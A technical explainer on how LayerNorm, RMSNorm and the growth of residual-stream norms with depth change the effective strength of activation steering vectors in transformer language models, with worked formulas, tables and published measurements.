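# How layer normalization and residual norm growth change the strength of steering vectors

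## Residual streams, steering vectors and normalization layers

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to its internal state to shift the output toward some behavior, such as refusing requests. The vector must be large enough to change the output but small enough to keep the text coherent. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) attributes the difficulty of choosing this size to the size of the internal states, which differs from layer to layer and tends to grow with depth. The size of the state matters because of normalization. Each part of the model rescales the state to a standard size before computing with it, which shrinks or enlarges the steering vector along with the rest of the state.

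### The residual stream

Large language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of numbers for each token position. That vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and a stack of blocks then updates it. Each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector.

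Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers before that point. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In most of the models discussed below, a sublayer updates it like this:

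h ← h + F(Norm(h))

Here h is the stream at one position, F is the attention or MLP sublayer, and Norm is the normalization. Attention also uses the normalized streams at earlier positions. After the last block, the model turns the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Sublayers only add to the residual stream, so whatever enters it stays there until a later sublayer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain MLP neurons and attention heads remove information this way. Steering relies on the same persistence. It adds a vector at one layer, the insertion layer, and every later sublayer takes the altered stream as input.

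*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note hosted by Columbia University's computer science department, argues that adding a steering vector changes the outputs of all later sublayers, mainly because the MLPs and the normalization are nonlinear. The stream at a later layer is therefore not just the original stream plus the vector. According to the note, steering works to some extent in practice, but this is an empirical finding that the additive architecture does not guarantee.

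### Making and adding a steering vector

The usual method uses two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior of interest. To find a direction for refusal, Vu and Nguyen used 416 harmful instructions and 512 harmless ones. They ran both sets through a model, recorded the activations (the internal vectors) at the last input token, averaged each set and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one. They did this at two points in every block, before the attention sublayer and before the MLP, which gave one candidate direction per point. They kept the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the rest and divided it by its length to get a vector v of length 1.

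Steering by addition is then one line, applied at the insertion layer:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the raw coefficient. Because v has length 1, α is the length of the added vector in the model's activation units. Some experimenters instead add the unscaled difference of means times a multiplier. The raw coefficient is then the multiplier times the length of that difference, so a difference of length 8 with a multiplier of 1.5 gives α = 12. Two experiments that both report "a coefficient of 1.5" may therefore have added vectors of very different lengths.

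Vu and Nguyen recorded activations after the normalization layers, whereas much earlier work used the raw residual stream. Rescaling v to length 1 removes the difference in size between the vectors these two choices produce, but their directions may still differ. Normalization divides each prompt's activation by its own size before averaging, so prompts with large activations count for less in the mean than they would in raw units.

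### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm as an alternative to batch normalization, which standardizes each number using its mean and standard deviation across a batch of training examples and falls back on stored averages when the model is in use. LayerNorm takes its statistics from the single vector in front of it. For a vector h with d entries,

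LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + b

where μ is the mean of the d entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gain g and the bias b are learned, with one value of each per dimension. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the variance to prevent division by zero.

LayerNorm computes μ and σ from the current activation, so adding a steering vector changes both, including the σ that divides the vector. If normalization used stored averages instead, it would scale the vector by a fixed factor.

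Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little to LayerNorm's success and that the division did the work. They dropped the subtraction:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h/RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

In experiments on translation and other tasks, RMSNorm gave results comparable to LayerNorm's and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) later tried a version with one gain for the whole vector in a 200-million-parameter language model, and it performed the same as LayerNorm in their setup (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*).

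Both calculations are short enough to do by hand for h = (7, −1, 5, 5), with gains of 1 and a bias of 0.

| Step | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract | the mean, 4, leaving (3, −5, 1, 1) | nothing |
| Divide by | σ = √(36/4) = 3 | RMS = √(100/4) = 5 |
| Result | (1, −1.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (1.4, −0.2, 1, 1) |
| Length of result | 2 | 2 |

The residual norm, r, is the Euclidean length of the stream vector, here √100 = 10. It always equals the RMS times √d, here 5 × 2, so dividing by the RMS leaves a vector of length √d whatever the input was. The learned gain then multiplies each dimension by its own fixed factor, which can change the length. With g = (1, 2, 1, 0.5), for example, the RMSNorm result becomes (1.4, −0.4, 1, 0.5), and its length falls from 2 to about 1.84.

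Multiplying the input by ten gives 10h = (70, −10, 50, 50), which has mean 40, standard deviation 30 and RMS 50, so both columns of the table end in the same result as before. Ba and colleagues proved for LayerNorm, and Zhang and Sennrich for RMSNorm, that scaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change the output. A sublayer that receives Norm(h) therefore gets no information about the length of h.

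LayerNorm and RMSNorm treat a uniform shift differently. Adding 3 to every entry of h gives (10, 2, 8, 8). LayerNorm subtracts the new mean of 7 and returns the same output as before, while RMSNorm returns about (1.31, 0.26, 1.05, 1.05). Any part of a steering vector that raises all dimensions equally therefore affects a sublayer behind RMSNorm but not one behind LayerNorm. When the entries of the input average zero, the two functions give the same output, apart from LayerNorm's learned bias.

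### Where the normalization sits

Transformers also differ in the placement of normalization, and placement determines whether the stream itself ever gets rescaled.

| Design | Sublayer update | What the model normalizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-norm | h ← Norm(h + F(h)) | the stream, after every addition |
| Pre-norm | h ← h + F(Norm(h)) | a copy of the stream, as the sublayer's input |
| Sandwich norm | h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | the sublayer's input and its output |

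The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), was post-norm. It worked at six layers but became hard to train at greater depth. Wang, Li and colleagues compared the two designs in *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) and found that they performed similarly in a six-layer translation system. With a 20-layer encoder, the post-norm version failed to train, while the pre-norm version scored 28.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, up from 27.1 for their six-layer pre-norm model. They attributed the difference to gradients, the signals used to update each weight during training. Gradients have to pass back through every normalization in a post-norm model, but have a direct path along the residual stream in a pre-norm model.

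Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the first steps of training. They proved that a freshly initialized post-norm model has large gradients near the output, which is why such models need a warm-up period with a very small learning rate. Their post-norm translation model scored 8.45 BLEU without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models matched the usual results without warm-up.

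A drawback of pre-norm is that nothing keeps the residual stream at a fixed size. In the RMSNorm example, the sublayer takes in (1.4, −0.2, 1, 1). If it returns (1, 1, 3, −1), the model adds this to the original h, not to the normalized copy, so the stream becomes (8, 0, 8, 4) and its norm grows from 10 to 12. The next sublayer takes in a normalized copy of the new stream, and so on up the stack. A post-norm layer given the same sum would have stored (1.33, 0, 1.33, 0.67), which has a norm of 2, and permanently lost the sum's original norm. Wang and colleagues noted that a sum of unnormalized outputs can grow excessively, so a pre-norm model needs one extra normalization at the top. Xiong and colleagues likewise put a final normalization just before the prediction, the first point at which the stream itself is normalized.

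Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced sandwich norm in *CogView* to control this growth in a 4-billion-parameter transformer that generates images from text. They trained it using 16-bit numbers to save memory. An ordinary pre-norm model broke down numerically within 1,000 training steps, and values in the deep layers could reach 10,000 to 100,000. They explained that a few dimensions with unusually large values stay large after normalization, the sublayer magnifies them and adds them back to the stream, and the next layer repeats the process. Sandwich norm applies another LayerNorm to each sublayer's output before the addition. They thought the problem was less serious in models trained only on text.

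In the running example, this second normalization turns the sublayer's output (1, 1, 3, −1) into (0.58, 0.58, 1.73, −0.58), again with length 2 before any gain. The stream's length then grows from 10 to about 11.1 instead of 12. Sandwich norm thus limits each sublayer's contribution to a size set by the learned gain. The stream still accumulates these contributions and, as in pre-norm, stays unnormalized between sublayers.

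Open-weight models currently use both pre-norm and sandwich norm. According to Vu and Nguyen, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply RMSNorm before each attention and MLP sublayer, and Gemma 2 also normalizes after them, which makes it a sandwich-norm model. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-4B as pre-norm with RMSNorm, the first Gemma models as pre-norm only, and Gemma 2, 3 and 4 as sandwich norm. Because the design can change within a model family, anyone steering a model not listed here should check its code or configuration.

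The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes "pre-norm and post-norm with RMSNorm", where "post-norm" means normalizing the sublayer's output before the addition. This design is sandwich norm, not the post-norm of 2017. Gemma 4 also has a scalar at each block that keeps activations within the range of 16-bit numbers. If that scalar multiplies the stream, it shrinks an earlier steering vector and the rest of the stream by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same, but a raw coefficient measured at one block would no longer carry over to the next.

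In both pre-norm and sandwich-norm models, steering adds αv to an unnormalized stream, but the next sublayer receives only a normalized copy. A steering vector of length 5 is half as long as the example stream h, which has norm 10, but one twentieth as long as 10h. Without steering, h and 10h would give the sublayers the same normalized input. Residual norms vary in this way between layers of real models, so the raw coefficient alone does not determine the effect.

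## Calculating what normalization does to an added vector

How much a steering vector changes a sublayer's input depends on the vector's length relative to the residual stream and the cosine of the angle between them. For RMSNorm, simple geometry gives the exact change before the learned gain is applied. LayerNorm's mean subtraction and the learned gains then require corrections.

### One addition, step by step

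Take the stream h at one token position, with residual norm r, and write û = h/r for the vector of length 1 that points the same way. An operator adds αv, where v also has length 1. The relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the residual norm:

ρ = α/r

The concept score c is the cosine of the angle between h and v, which equals the dot product û·v. A score of 1 means the stream already points along the steering direction, 0 means the two are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) splits every activation into r and c in the same way to compare six steering methods.

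The first step is the new norm. Expanding the square gives

‖h + αv‖² = r² + 2αrc + α²

and substituting α = ρr turns this into r²(1 + 2ρc + ρ²). The steered stream therefore has norm rk, where k = √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²).

The second step is the new concept score. Before steering, the part of h along v has length rc. The addition raises it to rc + α, or r(c + ρ). Dividing by the new norm gives

new concept score = (c + ρ)/k

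The third step is what the sublayer receives. RMSNorm rescales any vector to length √d, so without steering it returns √d·û. With steering it returns

√d·(h + αv)/(rk) = √d·(û/k + (ρ/k)v)

Normalization multiplies everything that was in the stream before the addition by 1/k and scales the steering direction to ρ/k. The residual norm affects the result only through ρ, so two streams with the same direction and the same ρ give the sublayer identical inputs even if their norms differ. The formulas hold for both pre-norm and sandwich-norm models.

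Suppose we add v = (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) with α = 5 to the example stream h = (7, −1, 5, 5), which has r = 10. Since v is perpendicular to h, c = 0, and ρ = 0.5. The sum is (7, −1, 8.54, 1.46). Its norm is 10√1.25 = 11.18, and dividing by its RMS of 5.59 gives (1.25, −0.18, 1.53, 0.26). Without steering, the sublayer would have received (1.4, −0.2, 1, 1). Steering multiplies the first two entries by 1/√1.25 = 0.894, even though v is zero in both of those dimensions. Adding the same αv to 10h gives ρ = 0.05, and the first entry only falls from 1.4 to 1.398.

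### How far the stream turns

Since RMSNorm fixes the length, all that an addition can do to the normalized vector is turn it. The angle θ between the original and the steered stream satisfies

tan θ = ρ√(1 − c²)/(1 + ρc)

When c = 0, this reduces to θ = arctan ρ. Assuming c = 0 is a sensible default because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the magnitude of c is typically around 1/64.

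| Relative strength ρ | Turn | New concept score | Earlier content multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.995 | 0.100 |

Up to about ρ = 0.5, the turn is nearly proportional to the coefficient. A strictly proportional rule would give 28.6° at ρ = 0.5, only two degrees more than the actual turn, but at ρ = 1 it would give 57.3° instead of 45°. Beyond that, the curve flattens quickly. Increasing ρ from 2 to 10 adds only 21°, and no coefficient reaches 90°. This flattening is called saturation. The added vector already dominates the sum, so making it longer barely changes the normalized state. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that a whole transformer's next-token scores also approach a fixed limit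 as the coefficient grows.

The last column shows how much normalization shrinks earlier content. At ρ = 1, that content reaches the sublayer at 71% of its former size. At ρ = 2, an MLP neuron that takes a weighted sum of its normalized input would receive less than half of its usual signal from earlier content, plus whatever v contributes. The steering direction has 0.447 of the normalized length and earlier content has 0.894 at ρ = 0.5, and these values swap at ρ = 2.

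Unsteered models contain the same kind of shrinkage. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examined "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI language model. These neurons sit in the final MLP and have large output weights, but they move the scores of all tokens by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their output can therefore matter only through the final normalization, where it raises the norm and shrinks the rest of the stream. Baroni and colleagues held each of three such neurons at its average activation, and the model's prediction error rose each time. When they repeated the test on a version of the model whose normalization divides by a constant, the effect vanished, so the neurons had influenced the predictions through the division.

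The angle flattens because the vector is added in a straight line and the sum is then rescaled. Other ways of moving a vector around a sphere behave differently. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper on residual connections, describes a family of updates that turn a vector by p·arctan(β/p), where β is the length of a perpendicular update divided by the vector's norm. Ordinary addition followed by rescaling is the case p = 1 and can never turn a vector by more than 90°. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches β and no longer flattens.

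### Small additions

For a small coefficient the formulas have a simpler version, the derivative of normalization. Let N(h) = √d·h/‖h‖ stand for RMSNorm before the gain, and change h by a small vector δ. Two things happen at once. The numerator changes by δ, and the norm in the denominator changes by approximately û·δ, because only movement along h lengthens or shortens it to first order. Putting the two together:

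N(h + δ) − N(h) ≈ (√d/r)(δ − (û·δ)û) = (√d/r)(I − ûûᵀ)δ

I is the identity matrix, and ûûᵀ extracts the part of a vector parallel to h. For a steering vector, δ = αv, so the change becomes √d·ρ(v − cû). Dividing the length of this change by √d gives the turn in radians, ρ√(1 − c²).

Because of the factor 1/r, the same vector has half the effect in a stream with twice the norm. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies how small disturbances grow or die out inside language models, likewise explains that if an earlier operation has multiplied the stream's norm by some factor, the next normalization divides the disturbance by that factor before it reaches the following nonlinear block.

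Suppose an operator adds a vector of length 20 at two places, both with c = 0. At the first, r = 100, so ρ is 0.2, the stream turns by 11.3°, and the concept score rises to 0.196. At the second, r = 488, so ρ is 0.041, the stream turns by 2.3°, and the concept score rises to 0.041. Matching the 11.3° turn there would take a vector of length 97.6. If someone tuned a raw coefficient at the first place and reused it at the second, the steering vector would appear to fail, although its direction may be just as good there.

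The matrix I − ûûᵀ removes the part of the steering vector that is parallel to h, so that part has no first-order effect. When c = 1, the steering vector has no effect at any positive strength, because h + αû is a longer copy of h. A vector pointing opposite to h does nothing until α exceeds r, when the normalized vector flips to its opposite. For vectors between these extremes, the parallel part still matters at larger strengths, because it changes the norm that divides everything else. The term 1 + ρc in the exact angle formula accounts for this effect.

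Lei (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, proves the derivative and shows how much removing the parallel component can matter. Lei disturbed the weights of a random two-layer network with Gaussian weights in two ways, keeping the disturbances the same size. When the weights changed in magnitude but kept their signs, about 64% of the energy (the squared length) of the resulting output change lay along the existing output. When a few weights flipped sign, the output change was almost entirely perpendicular to the existing output, so about 2.75 times as much energy remained after the projection. The result is for this small network only, and Lei's attempt to show that the factor compounds across layers failed. But a steering vector goes through the same projection, so two steering vectors of equal length can differ in effect because of their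 angle to the stream.

Lei also bounds the error of the small-addition formula. If ρ, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the stream, is at most 0.05, the error is at most 0.8% of the length of the normalized vector, whatever the number of dimensions. For ρ up to 0.1, the bound is 3.7%. For a perpendicular vector, the exact error is √(1 + ρ²) − 1, which is 0.5% of that length at ρ = 0.1, well inside the bound, but 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 41% at ρ = 1. As a share of the change that steering causes, the error is larger, about 5% at ρ = 0.1. The small-addition formula is good enough for comparing weak interventions across layers, but there is little reason to use it to predict a strong one, since the exact formula takes no more computation.

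### When the stream already contains the concept

Adding a vector and subtracting it have mirror-image effects only when the concept score c is 0. The following table is for a stream with c = 0.3, which already leans toward the concept and starts 72.5° from v.

| Relative strength ρ | New concept score | Turn | Earlier content multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.59 | 53.7° | 0.85 |
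| −0.5 | −0.21 | 29.3° | 1.03 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 17.5° | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22.5° | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 36.3° | 0.62 |

Subtracting a vector half as long as the residual stream turns this stream by 29.3°, while adding the same vector turns it by 22.5°. Part of the subtracted vector cancels the stream's existing component along v, which shortens the stream, and normalization then scales up what remains. At ρ = −0.3, the subtraction removes exactly that component. The norm falls to 95% of r, so normalization enlarges everything perpendicular to v by about 5%. Moderate negative steering can therefore slightly strengthen unrelated content, whereas any positive steering of this stream weakens it.

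The sign of c differs between real prompts. Vu and Nguyen projected normalized activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct onto each layer's refusal direction and found that harmful and harmless instructions had projections of opposite sign. Adding the refusal direction with one fixed coefficient therefore steers some streams that already lean toward refusal and others that lean away from it. For two streams of equal norm, one with c = 0.3 and the other with c = −0.3, adding a vector with ρ = 0.5 turns the second stream further (29.3° versus 22.5°) but leaves it with a lower concept score (0.21 versus 0.64). Turn and final concept score are different measures of success, so it helps to say which one a coefficient is meant to hold constant.

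To hold the final score constant, Aparin and Gaintseva solve the formula for the coefficient. If γ is the desired concept score, then

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For a target of γ = 0.5, a perpendicular stream needs ρ = 0.58. A stream with c = 0.3 needs only 0.25, and one with c = −0.3 needs 0.85, more than three times as much. The required α also scales with r, which varies between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva tested the effect of ignoring this variation in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered at a layer three quarters of the way through each model and chose one coefficient so that the average concept score hit the target. Individual tokens' scores varied widely around that average. Solving for a separate coefficient at each token removed nearly all of the spread, as the algebra guarantees. We can't tell from the geometry whether a smaller spread also produces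 better text.

### Mean subtraction and learned gains

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the part of the vector along the uniform direction, in which all entries are equal. Zhang and colleagues describe the full normalization as two projections, first onto the vectors whose entries average zero, then onto those of length √d within that set.

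The first of these projections is linear, so centering the steered stream gives the centered h plus the centered αv. The formulas above still hold if r, α and c are computed from the centered vectors. The correction can be large in a small example. Centering h = (7, −1, 5, 5) gives (3, −5, 1, 1), which reduces the norm from 10 to 6. The steering direction (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) already has zero mean, so it keeps its full length. With α = 5, the relative strength is therefore 0.83 instead of 0.5, and the turn is 39.8° instead of 26.6°. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a vector with no special relation to the uniform direction has very little length along it, so the correction is small. It would be large only if h had a large component along that direction, which can be checked by comparing the norm of h before and after subtracting the mean.

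RMSNorm multiplies each dimension by a learned gain after the division, which turns the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the dimensions. According to Zhang and colleagues, it stays a sphere only when all gains have the same absolute value. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes how LayerNorm's gains also tilt the plane of zero-mean vectors, so the ellipsoid's axes need not line up with the dimensions.

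None of this alters the shrinkage factor. Since the gains are the same whatever the input, the sublayer still receives the earlier content multiplied by 1/k in every dimension. What changes is the angle. If the gains happen to be large in the dimensions where v is large, steering has more effect than ρ suggests, and if they are small there it has less. To calculate the angle after the gains, multiply both û and v by them, entry by entry, and use

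ρ after gains = ρ·‖g ⊙ v‖/‖g ⊙ û‖

together with the cosine between the two multiplied vectors. In the running example with g = (1, 2, 1, 0.5), the relative strength falls from 0.5 to 0.43, the concept score rises from 0 to 0.37, and the turn drops from 26.6° to 19.1°. Most of the difference comes from the fourth dimension, where the gain halves both the stream and the steering vector. The attention and MLP sublayers of one block have separate gains, so a single steered stream can give them different angles.

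It still makes sense to state a vector's strength before the gains are applied. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that the neighboring layers can absorb the mean subtraction, gains and bias, because these are fixed linear operations or shifts. The sublayer's first weight matrix already stretches and rotates its input, and the gains only add one more stretch. Only the division by the scale depends on the current activation, and ρ and c describe its effect.

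*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the exact derivative of RMSNorm, including the gains and ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero. The gains multiply the vector after the projection. Without ε, the projection would remove the parallel part entirely. With it, a fraction ε/RMS² remains, which is negligible unless the activations are tiny. The paper applies the formula to training, where the same factor 1/r shrinks the gradient that passes back through the normalization. A token with a larger activation norm therefore sends smaller gradients to earlier layers, just as a steering vector of a given length has a smaller effect on that token after normalization.

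### Holding the scale fixed

In many analyses of language models, researchers avoid this geometry by treating the scale as a constant. They run the model once, store the number by which each normalization divided its input, and reuse that number to calculate the effect of changing part of the stream. They call this freezing LayerNorm. It makes the path from a vector in the stream to the next sublayer's input linear, which is convenient but can mislead in two ways.

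If the analysis keeps the unsteered scale, it predicts an input of √d(û + ρv), but the true input is that vector divided by k. The prediction therefore has the right direction but the wrong length. For a perpendicular vector, it is 12% too long at ρ = 0.5, 41% too long at ρ = 1, and more than twice the true length at ρ = 2. It also omits saturation, since doubling α always doubles the predicted contribution of v and never shrinks the earlier content.

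Freezing the scale causes errors for small additions too. *Transforming Rank* (2026) factors the derivative into the rescaling √d/r and the projection I − ûûᵀ, and shows that holding the scale constant keeps the rescaling but drops the projection. The paper uses this "detached" normalization, which has the same output as RMSNorm but a different derivative, as a control. For steering, dropping the projection means treating the part of the vector parallel to h as if it had an effect.

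The relative error does not go away when the vector is small. Suppose a token's score is proportional to the dot product of the final normalized stream and the token's output vector w, and that û·w = 0.3, v·w = 0.1 and c = 0.2. The frozen analysis predicts a change in the score proportional to v·w = 0.1. The true change is proportional to v·w − c(û·w) = 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. The estimate is 2.5 times too large at any small ρ, because the estimate and the true change shrink together. The error should be worst for tokens that the stream already strongly favors, since û·w is largest for them.

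Baroni and colleagues measured the size of the error in GPT-2 Small. They tested direct logit attribution, which estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to a token's score by passing its output through the final LayerNorm with the stored scale. To get the true value, they subtracted the component from the final residual stream, recalculated the normalization and took the difference. Over 1,000 text sequences, the estimates for the correct next token were off by 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The experiment removed single attention heads, whereas steering adds a vector, so 49% isn't an estimate of the error for any particular steering vector. The result does show that the error can be serious for vectors that a model writes in ordinary use.

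The same team built models in which a fixed scale is exact. They replaced LayerNorm's division with division by a constant, the average standard deviation at that point in the network, and fine-tuned the model to compensate. Replacing every normalization at once damaged the model beyond recovery, so they replaced one at a time and let the model recover after each step. They also added a training penalty that kept the standard deviation of the residual stream similar across token positions. The procedure worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, the resulting models' cross-entropy loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model's median loss was close to the original's, but its average loss became very large because the model was extremely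 overconfident on a very small number of sequences.

In these models, direct logit attribution had exactly zero error. A vector of a given length also changes a sublayer's input by the same amount at every position, regardless of the residual norm, so raw coefficients would be comparable across positions. Baroni and colleagues did not test steering, however, and they have not extended the method to more recent model families. In a standard model, layer normalization still divides the residual, so the coefficient has to be interpreted alongside the residual norm.

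Baroni and colleagues also tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching uses a derivative to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation from another. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing many of its errors, because the derivative vanishes along the stream's own direction. On 480 prompts, attribution patching was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm than in the one with it. They concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer. The formulas for ρ and c give the exact input to the next sublayer, but the attention and MLP computations that follow are also nonlinear, so an operator still has to measure how the model's output responds to a given turn.

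## Measuring how residual norms change with depth

The relative strength of a steering vector depends on the residual norm r, which an operator has to measure because a model's configuration doesn't specify it. These measurements form a norm profile, which gives the typical residual norm at each layer and how much the norm varies between tokens. The typical norm can differ by a factor of ten or more between layers of the same model.

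### Recording a norm profile

The operator runs a set of prompts through the unsteered model, records the residual stream norm ‖h‖ at each layer and token position, and summarizes the norms for each layer. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on the inputs.

The prompts should resemble the text that the model will process while steered, including any chat formatting. Aparin and Gaintseva recorded the norm at the last prompt token of Gemma-2-9B, three quarters of the way through the model, on ten kinds of text. The standard deviation of the norm was 17% of the mean on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers. One way to check whether there are enough prompts is to split them in half and compare the two profiles.

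The first token doesn't belong in the profile because its norm can be many times larger than those of other tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that it is about 14 times larger in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Padding tokens, which fill short prompts up to a common length, can have equally irregular norms. Norms also differ among the remaining positions, so it helps to keep separate profiles for the last prompt token, the earlier prompt tokens and the generated tokens. If the operator steers only during generation, only the profile for generated tokens matters.

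The norm r should be measured just before the steering vector is added, at the same point in the block. A vector can be added before attention, between attention and the MLP, or after the MLP. The state after one block is also the state before the next, so two programs can give the same norm different layer numbers. Activations taken after a normalization layer, like those Vu and Nguyen used to find their refusal direction, can't be used to measure r because normalization has already divided it out.

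The median describes the center of the norm distribution better than the mean because it is less sensitive to outliers and converts directly into relative strength. Since ρ = α/r falls whenever r rises, the median of ρ is α divided by the median norm. For example, if three tokens have norms of 50, 100 and 300 and α = 30, their relative strengths are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the median is 30/100 = 0.3. Dividing α by the mean norm of 150 gives 0.2, which understates the relative strength for the typical token. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the norm are a convenient measure of spread because dividing α by each gives the range of ρ for the middle 80% of tokens. Papers more often report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

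*GEMS* (2026), a paper on steering, reports one model's residual norm profile on a fixed text. The first two columns below come from that profile, and the last two apply the formulas for ρ and the turn to a vector of length 4 perpendicular to the residual stream.

| Layer | Residual norm | Relative strength ρ | Turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 62° |
| 8 | 8.38 | 0.48 | 26° |
| 16 | 12.08 | 0.33 | 18° |
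| 20 | 20.01 | 0.20 | 11° |
| 25 | 39.66 | 0.10 | 6° |

The same vector would dominate the residual stream at layer 0 but barely change it at layer 25. The norm also grows unevenly, rising by 3% from layer 16 to layer 17 and by 32% from layer 18 to layer 19, so interpolating between a few measured layers can produce large errors.

### Early measurements in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, interpretability researchers compared how residual norms change with depth in a range of open models. Their main case was GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers. They ran dozens of prompts through it, most written by GPT-4 to resemble the model's training text, and left out the first token. From layer 5 to layer 41, the residual norm grew by a nearly constant factor of about 1.045 per layer.

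Growth of 4.5% per layer compounds to a factor of 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9 over 36 layers. A steering vector with a fixed raw coefficient is therefore about a fifth as strong, relative to the residual stream, at layer 41 as at layer 5. The earlier example of streams with norms of 100 and 488 has the same ratio.

In most of the models tested, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In the smallest ones, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Small, it grew faster than exponentially. In some EleutherAI models, it fell in the late layers. The researchers hadn't expected this drop, because they thought it would be hard for a layer to reduce the stream's norm when it receives only a normalized copy of the stream.

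### Why the stream grows

Adding a sublayer's output multiplies the residual norm by √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²), the same formula as for a steering vector, with ρ and c now describing the output. To increase the norm by 4.5%, an output must be 4.5% as long as the stream if it points along the stream, but about 30% as long if it is perpendicular. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs were too short to explain the growth if their directions were unrelated to the stream's, so they must have pointed partly along it.

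The norm's growth over many layers depends on the length and direction of each layer's output. The following table gives three simple cases, ignoring the length of the original embedding.

| Output of each layer | Norm at depth ℓ | Growth from layer 20 to layer 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant length, perpendicular to the stream | proportional to √ℓ | 1.4 times |
| Constant length, along the stream | proportional to ℓ | 2 times |
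| Constant fraction of the stream's length | exponential | 2.4 times, at 4.5% per layer |

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that, in pre-norm models, the variance of the stream's entries increases linearly with the number of layers, so the norm increases with the square root of the number of layers. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the norm can grow roughly linearly early in training, when layer outputs still point in about the same direction as the embedding.

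*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the variance as growing exponentially, but its lemma only places the growth somewhere between linear and exponential. The lemma's formula multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer. Taken literally, that adds about half a unit to σ per layer, so the norm would grow linearly.

GPT-2 XL is closest to the third case. This is puzzling because normalization gives every sublayer an input of standard size, so it is not obvious why late sublayers would write longer outputs. The 2023 researchers considered two explanations. The weights of later layers might be larger, so that the growth is built into the model, or information about the stream's scale might survive normalization in another form.

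As an example of the second explanation, suppose two normalized inputs have equal length, but one contains a single feature (a pattern that some neuron detects) and the other contains two. If each neuron outputs 1 when it detects its feature and 0 otherwise, the first input produces the output (1, 0), of length 1, and the second produces (1, 1), of length 1.41. If streams accumulate features with depth, the outputs could get longer even though the normalized inputs do not.

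To tell the explanations apart, the researchers looked for growth that didn't depend on what was in the residual stream. Each of the 25 attention heads in a GPT-2 XL layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix before writing the result. The Frobenius norm of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) determines the typical length of the output for a random input. This norm grew exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the norms of the real attention outputs. The researchers also fed random vectors, normalized to mean 0 and variance 1, into the MLP of every layer. From layer 30 to layer 43, the norms of the resulting outputs grew at the same rate as those of the real MLP outputs.

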